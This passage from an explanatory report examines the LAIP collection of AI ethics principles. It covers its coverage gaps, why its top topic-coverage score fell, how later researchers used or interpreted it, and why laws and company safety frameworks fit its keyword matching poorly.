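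Some of the early gaps had closed. The list includes Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, both absent in 2018, and a 2020 compilation from PDPC, the initials of Singapore's data protection commission. At least seven labels are Chinese, compared with one proposal in 2018, and they include the large technology companies Tencent and Baidu. TechNode wrote in 2019 that neither company had published its principles and that most statements by their representatives were in Chinese, for a Chinese audience. The two entries may therefore come from such statements. If so, LAIP includes statements that Jobin and colleagues could not cover in their review because they did not read Chinese.

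The list also suggests that the founders relaxed their rules for inclusion. In 2018 they accepted only principles for the general governance of AI, but the newer labels include GE Healthcare, NATO, the British defence ministry and a set of Beijing principles on AI for children. Younas and Zeng may have found some of these elsewhere, though they cite no other source for the list.

By February 2022, the founders had added UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence to LAIP's comparison matrix, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, had agreed to the text in late 2021. Zeng was one of the 24 experts who drafted it, and he later represented China in the talks between governments.

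As with the Harmonious AI Principles, a founder of LAIP had helped to write UNESCO's text. But leaving it out would have been much harder to defend, because few other documents on AI ethics have the agreement of so many governments.

### The site today

An undated project page from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance describes LAIP's aims but not its current topics, its latest additions or how it sorts documents by region. The newest labels in Younas and Zeng's list are from 2022, although they visited the site in May 2024. Additions may have slowed by then, or they may have left out newer documents. They divide the documents into national and regional, sector-specific, corporate and other texts, but don't attribute this grouping to LAIP.

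LAIP's aims have widened since 2018. According to the project page, LAIP also covers the "social and technical practices" that go with the principles. The page ends with the sentence "Linking and synthesis are for Optimizing Symbiosis." Zeng's slides use nearly the same phrase to explain Harmonious AI, the founders' school of thought. So the project now presents linking principles as a step towards a goal that most of their issuers never adopted. That goal could affect which topics the founders consider worth listing, but it doesn't affect which words the software matches.

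Other people sometimes credit LAIP with more than it does. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of AI governance in several regions, accurately says the project aims to map where principles agree and differ, but adds that this work provides a foundation for more consistent enforcement. LAIP compares the text of the principles, and none of its published descriptions mentions data on whether anyone enforces them.

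### Why no proposal covered more than 70% in 2020

In 2018, one proposal mentioned all ten topics. Two years later, Zeng reported that no proposal covered more than 70% of the "finer topics". The slides do not list these topics or give their number.

The documents did not have to get worse for the top score to fall. Take an invented statement: "Companies must check hiring software for bias, keep applicants' data secret and test every product before release." On a list of three broad topics (fairness, privacy and safety), it covers all three and scores 100%. Now suppose someone splits each topic in two:

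- fairness into bias and access for disabled people
- privacy into secrecy and consent
- safety into testing and human control

The statement covers bias, secrecy and testing, so it scores three out of six, or 50%, without a word having changed.

Splitting topics can also raise a score, as it does for SAP when safety and security are counted separately, but a document that starts at 100% can only keep that score or drop below it.

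The collection's growth cannot have caused the drop either, because adding documents never lowers the highest score. The drop must come from the new topics or from changes in the extracts or the matching, unless the founders removed the top-scoring proposal of 2018.

The finer list is probably better for comparing statements. If a second invented statement also required applicants' consent, both statements would score 100% on the broad list but 50% and 67% on the finer one. Zeng used the 2020 result to argue that proposals complete each other, but it is weaker evidence for that, because anyone can make a list so detailed that no document covers all of it. Whether the gaps matter depends on whether the missing topics belong in every proposal, which the percentage doesn't show.

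### A starting point for 200 hand-coded documents

Corrêa and colleagues, a mostly Brazilian team, used LAIP as a list of documents and did the comparison themselves. They wanted to know whether the world agrees on principles for AI and thought earlier reviews had looked at too few texts. They also objected to choosing documents by how well known they were, because they thought a description of global opinion should include little-known issuers.

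They began with LAIP's 90 documents and 167 from an inventory that AlgorithmWatch, a non-governmental organisation, had launched in April 2019. After removing duplicates, they searched the web for more, using phrases such as "Artificial Intelligence Principles", "Data Ethics" and "Robotics Ethics". Their scope was therefore wider than LAIP's, which leaves out traditional principles on robotics. They ended with 200 documents from 37 countries, so at least 57 of the 257 entries on the two lists must have been removed, as duplicates or for other reasons such as language.

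Team members each read a share of the documents and recorded each document's issuer, country, year, length and principles, along with the words explaining each principle. One person then reviewed all the work, and the team settled doubtful cases together. They merged similar principles into 17 groups. Each group had to appear in more than ten documents and be distinct enough that merging it into another group would change that other group's meaning.

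Corrêa and colleagues found that the most common theme in companies' documents was reliability, which appeared in 87.5% of them. This theme also includes safety, security and trustworthiness, so a company that promised only "trustworthy" AI would count. The founders claim that many AI companies have not taken safety seriously, but even with this broad grouping, the figure makes it harder to say that companies ignore safety in their statements.

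About two thirds of the 200 documents in the merged collection came from North America and Western Europe. North America supplied 69 (34.5%), including 58 from the United States. Western Europe supplied 63 (31.5%), including 24 from the United Kingdom and 20 from Germany. East Asia supplied 23 (11.5%), including 11 from China and eight from Japan. Latin America supplied seven (3.5%), and India and Africa supplied one each (0.5%). These are shares of the combined sample, and LAIP's own could differ.

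This is partly because the team used only documents written in or translated into English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish. The 2022 preprint also lists Chinese, but the published paper does not. The published paper's list would exclude any untranslated Chinese documents in LAIP, which would remove some of what made LAIP different from other collections.

The two starting lists also had gaps, and merging them would do little to improve coverage of regions that both had missed. According to the preprint, AlgorithmWatch's inventory contained nothing from Latin America and only two documents from southern Africa and southern Asia.

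Format also affects which documents are found. Corrêa and colleagues point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states have data protection and privacy laws, and that Mauritius has published an AI strategy. Africans were discussing these questions, but often in laws, strategies and academic papers instead of guidelines. LAIP's original preference for itemised principles would make such work even harder to find.

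### Whether shared words show that cultures agree

Younas used LAIP very differently, as evidence of "deep ethical convergence despite cultural diversity". Younas argues that people from different cultures create ethical values together when they meet and exchange ideas, and cites LAIP as a sign that this is already happening. In support, Younas lists ten recurring themes: fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability, human well-being, sustainability, collaboration, long-term responsibility and human dignity.

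Younas drew these themes from an "interpretive reading" of the project's keyword system, which the founders created, not from a count of documents from each region or a reading of a sample of them. Six of the ten themes were LAIP topics in 2018, and well-being and dignity were keywords for the topic of humanity. The list therefore mainly shows what Zeng and colleagues were looking for. To show convergence, one would at least need to know how many documents from each culture contain each theme.

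Even good counts would not be enough, because issuers use the same word for different demands. Corrêa and colleagues compared how documents explain their principles. The Internet Society, a non-profit, connects fairness with AI that provides social and economic opportunities for all. A New Zealand document defines fairness as AI that does not unjustly harm, a standard an issuer could meet without creating any opportunities.

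Younas accepts that meanings differ, and suggests that fairness might rest on equity in Western rights-based ethics, on social harmony in Confucian thought and on divine justice in Islamic law. In this view, the important thing is that people from each tradition recognise the same questions as worth discussing. LAIP gives some support to this more modest claim. But agreeing that fairness is a question is far from deep ethical agreement, since people who disagree bitterly about fairness also think it worth discussing.

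Younas notes that many frameworks refer to or echo others and sees this as a conversation between regions, but it could equally mean that a few influential texts were widely copied. Younas and Zeng wrote in 2024 that smaller countries often import technology and adopt the ethical guidelines that come with it. They could find no principles from Central Asia, only earlier suggestions that the region needed its own, so they proposed seven. If a country adopts foreign principles along with foreign software, the matching wording is evidence of trade more than of shared values.

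A fairer test would give readers the passages without the issuers' names and ask them to record what each passage recommends. If recommendations from different regions differed no more than those from the same region, the case for convergence would be much stronger. Even then, a statement by a government or company may not represent the culture around it.

Younas's study is not an independent check on LAIP. Younas was Zeng's doctoral student and co-wrote the 2024 paper on Central Asia. According to Younas's website, *AI Governance, Technology Law & Cross-Cultural Ethics*, Younas now works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) lists Zeng as the institute's founding dean. These ties do not make the study's argument wrong, and its weaknesses do not depend on them.

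### New principles, laws and company rules

Governments still publish the kind of document that LAIP was built to collect. In August 2026, South Korea announced national AI ethics principles with three core values, including human dignity and the common good, and seven guidelines. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) reported that experts criticised the principles for lacking legal force and specific standards for putting them into practice. An itemised list like this would fit easily into LAIP, but the case-based guidance and sector checklists that the government promised to develop later would not, because their value is in the detail.

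Binding laws are a poor fit for the same reason. A law usually sets out who must do what, often with exceptions and penalties, and a topic match records none of this. Binding laws were rare when Corrêa and colleagues did their review. Of the documents they reviewed, 98% included non-binding guidance and 4.5% proposed legally binding rules, with some doing both.

The safety frameworks that AI companies write for their own models raise a similar difficulty. A company might promise to delay a model's release if the model passes a certain test of dangerous skills. LAIP could put the promise under safety, but a reader comparing two companies would want to know which test each one uses and what score triggers the delay.

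Digital Policy Alert, which publishes tools for comparing AI rules, works at this level of detail. Its staff tag the individual requirements in each rulebook and examine how they differ, even when they implement the same principle. For example, several jurisdictions require watermarks, but for different types of content. A search for "watermark" would find all of those rules, but a company would still have to read each one to learn which of its images or videos need a mark.
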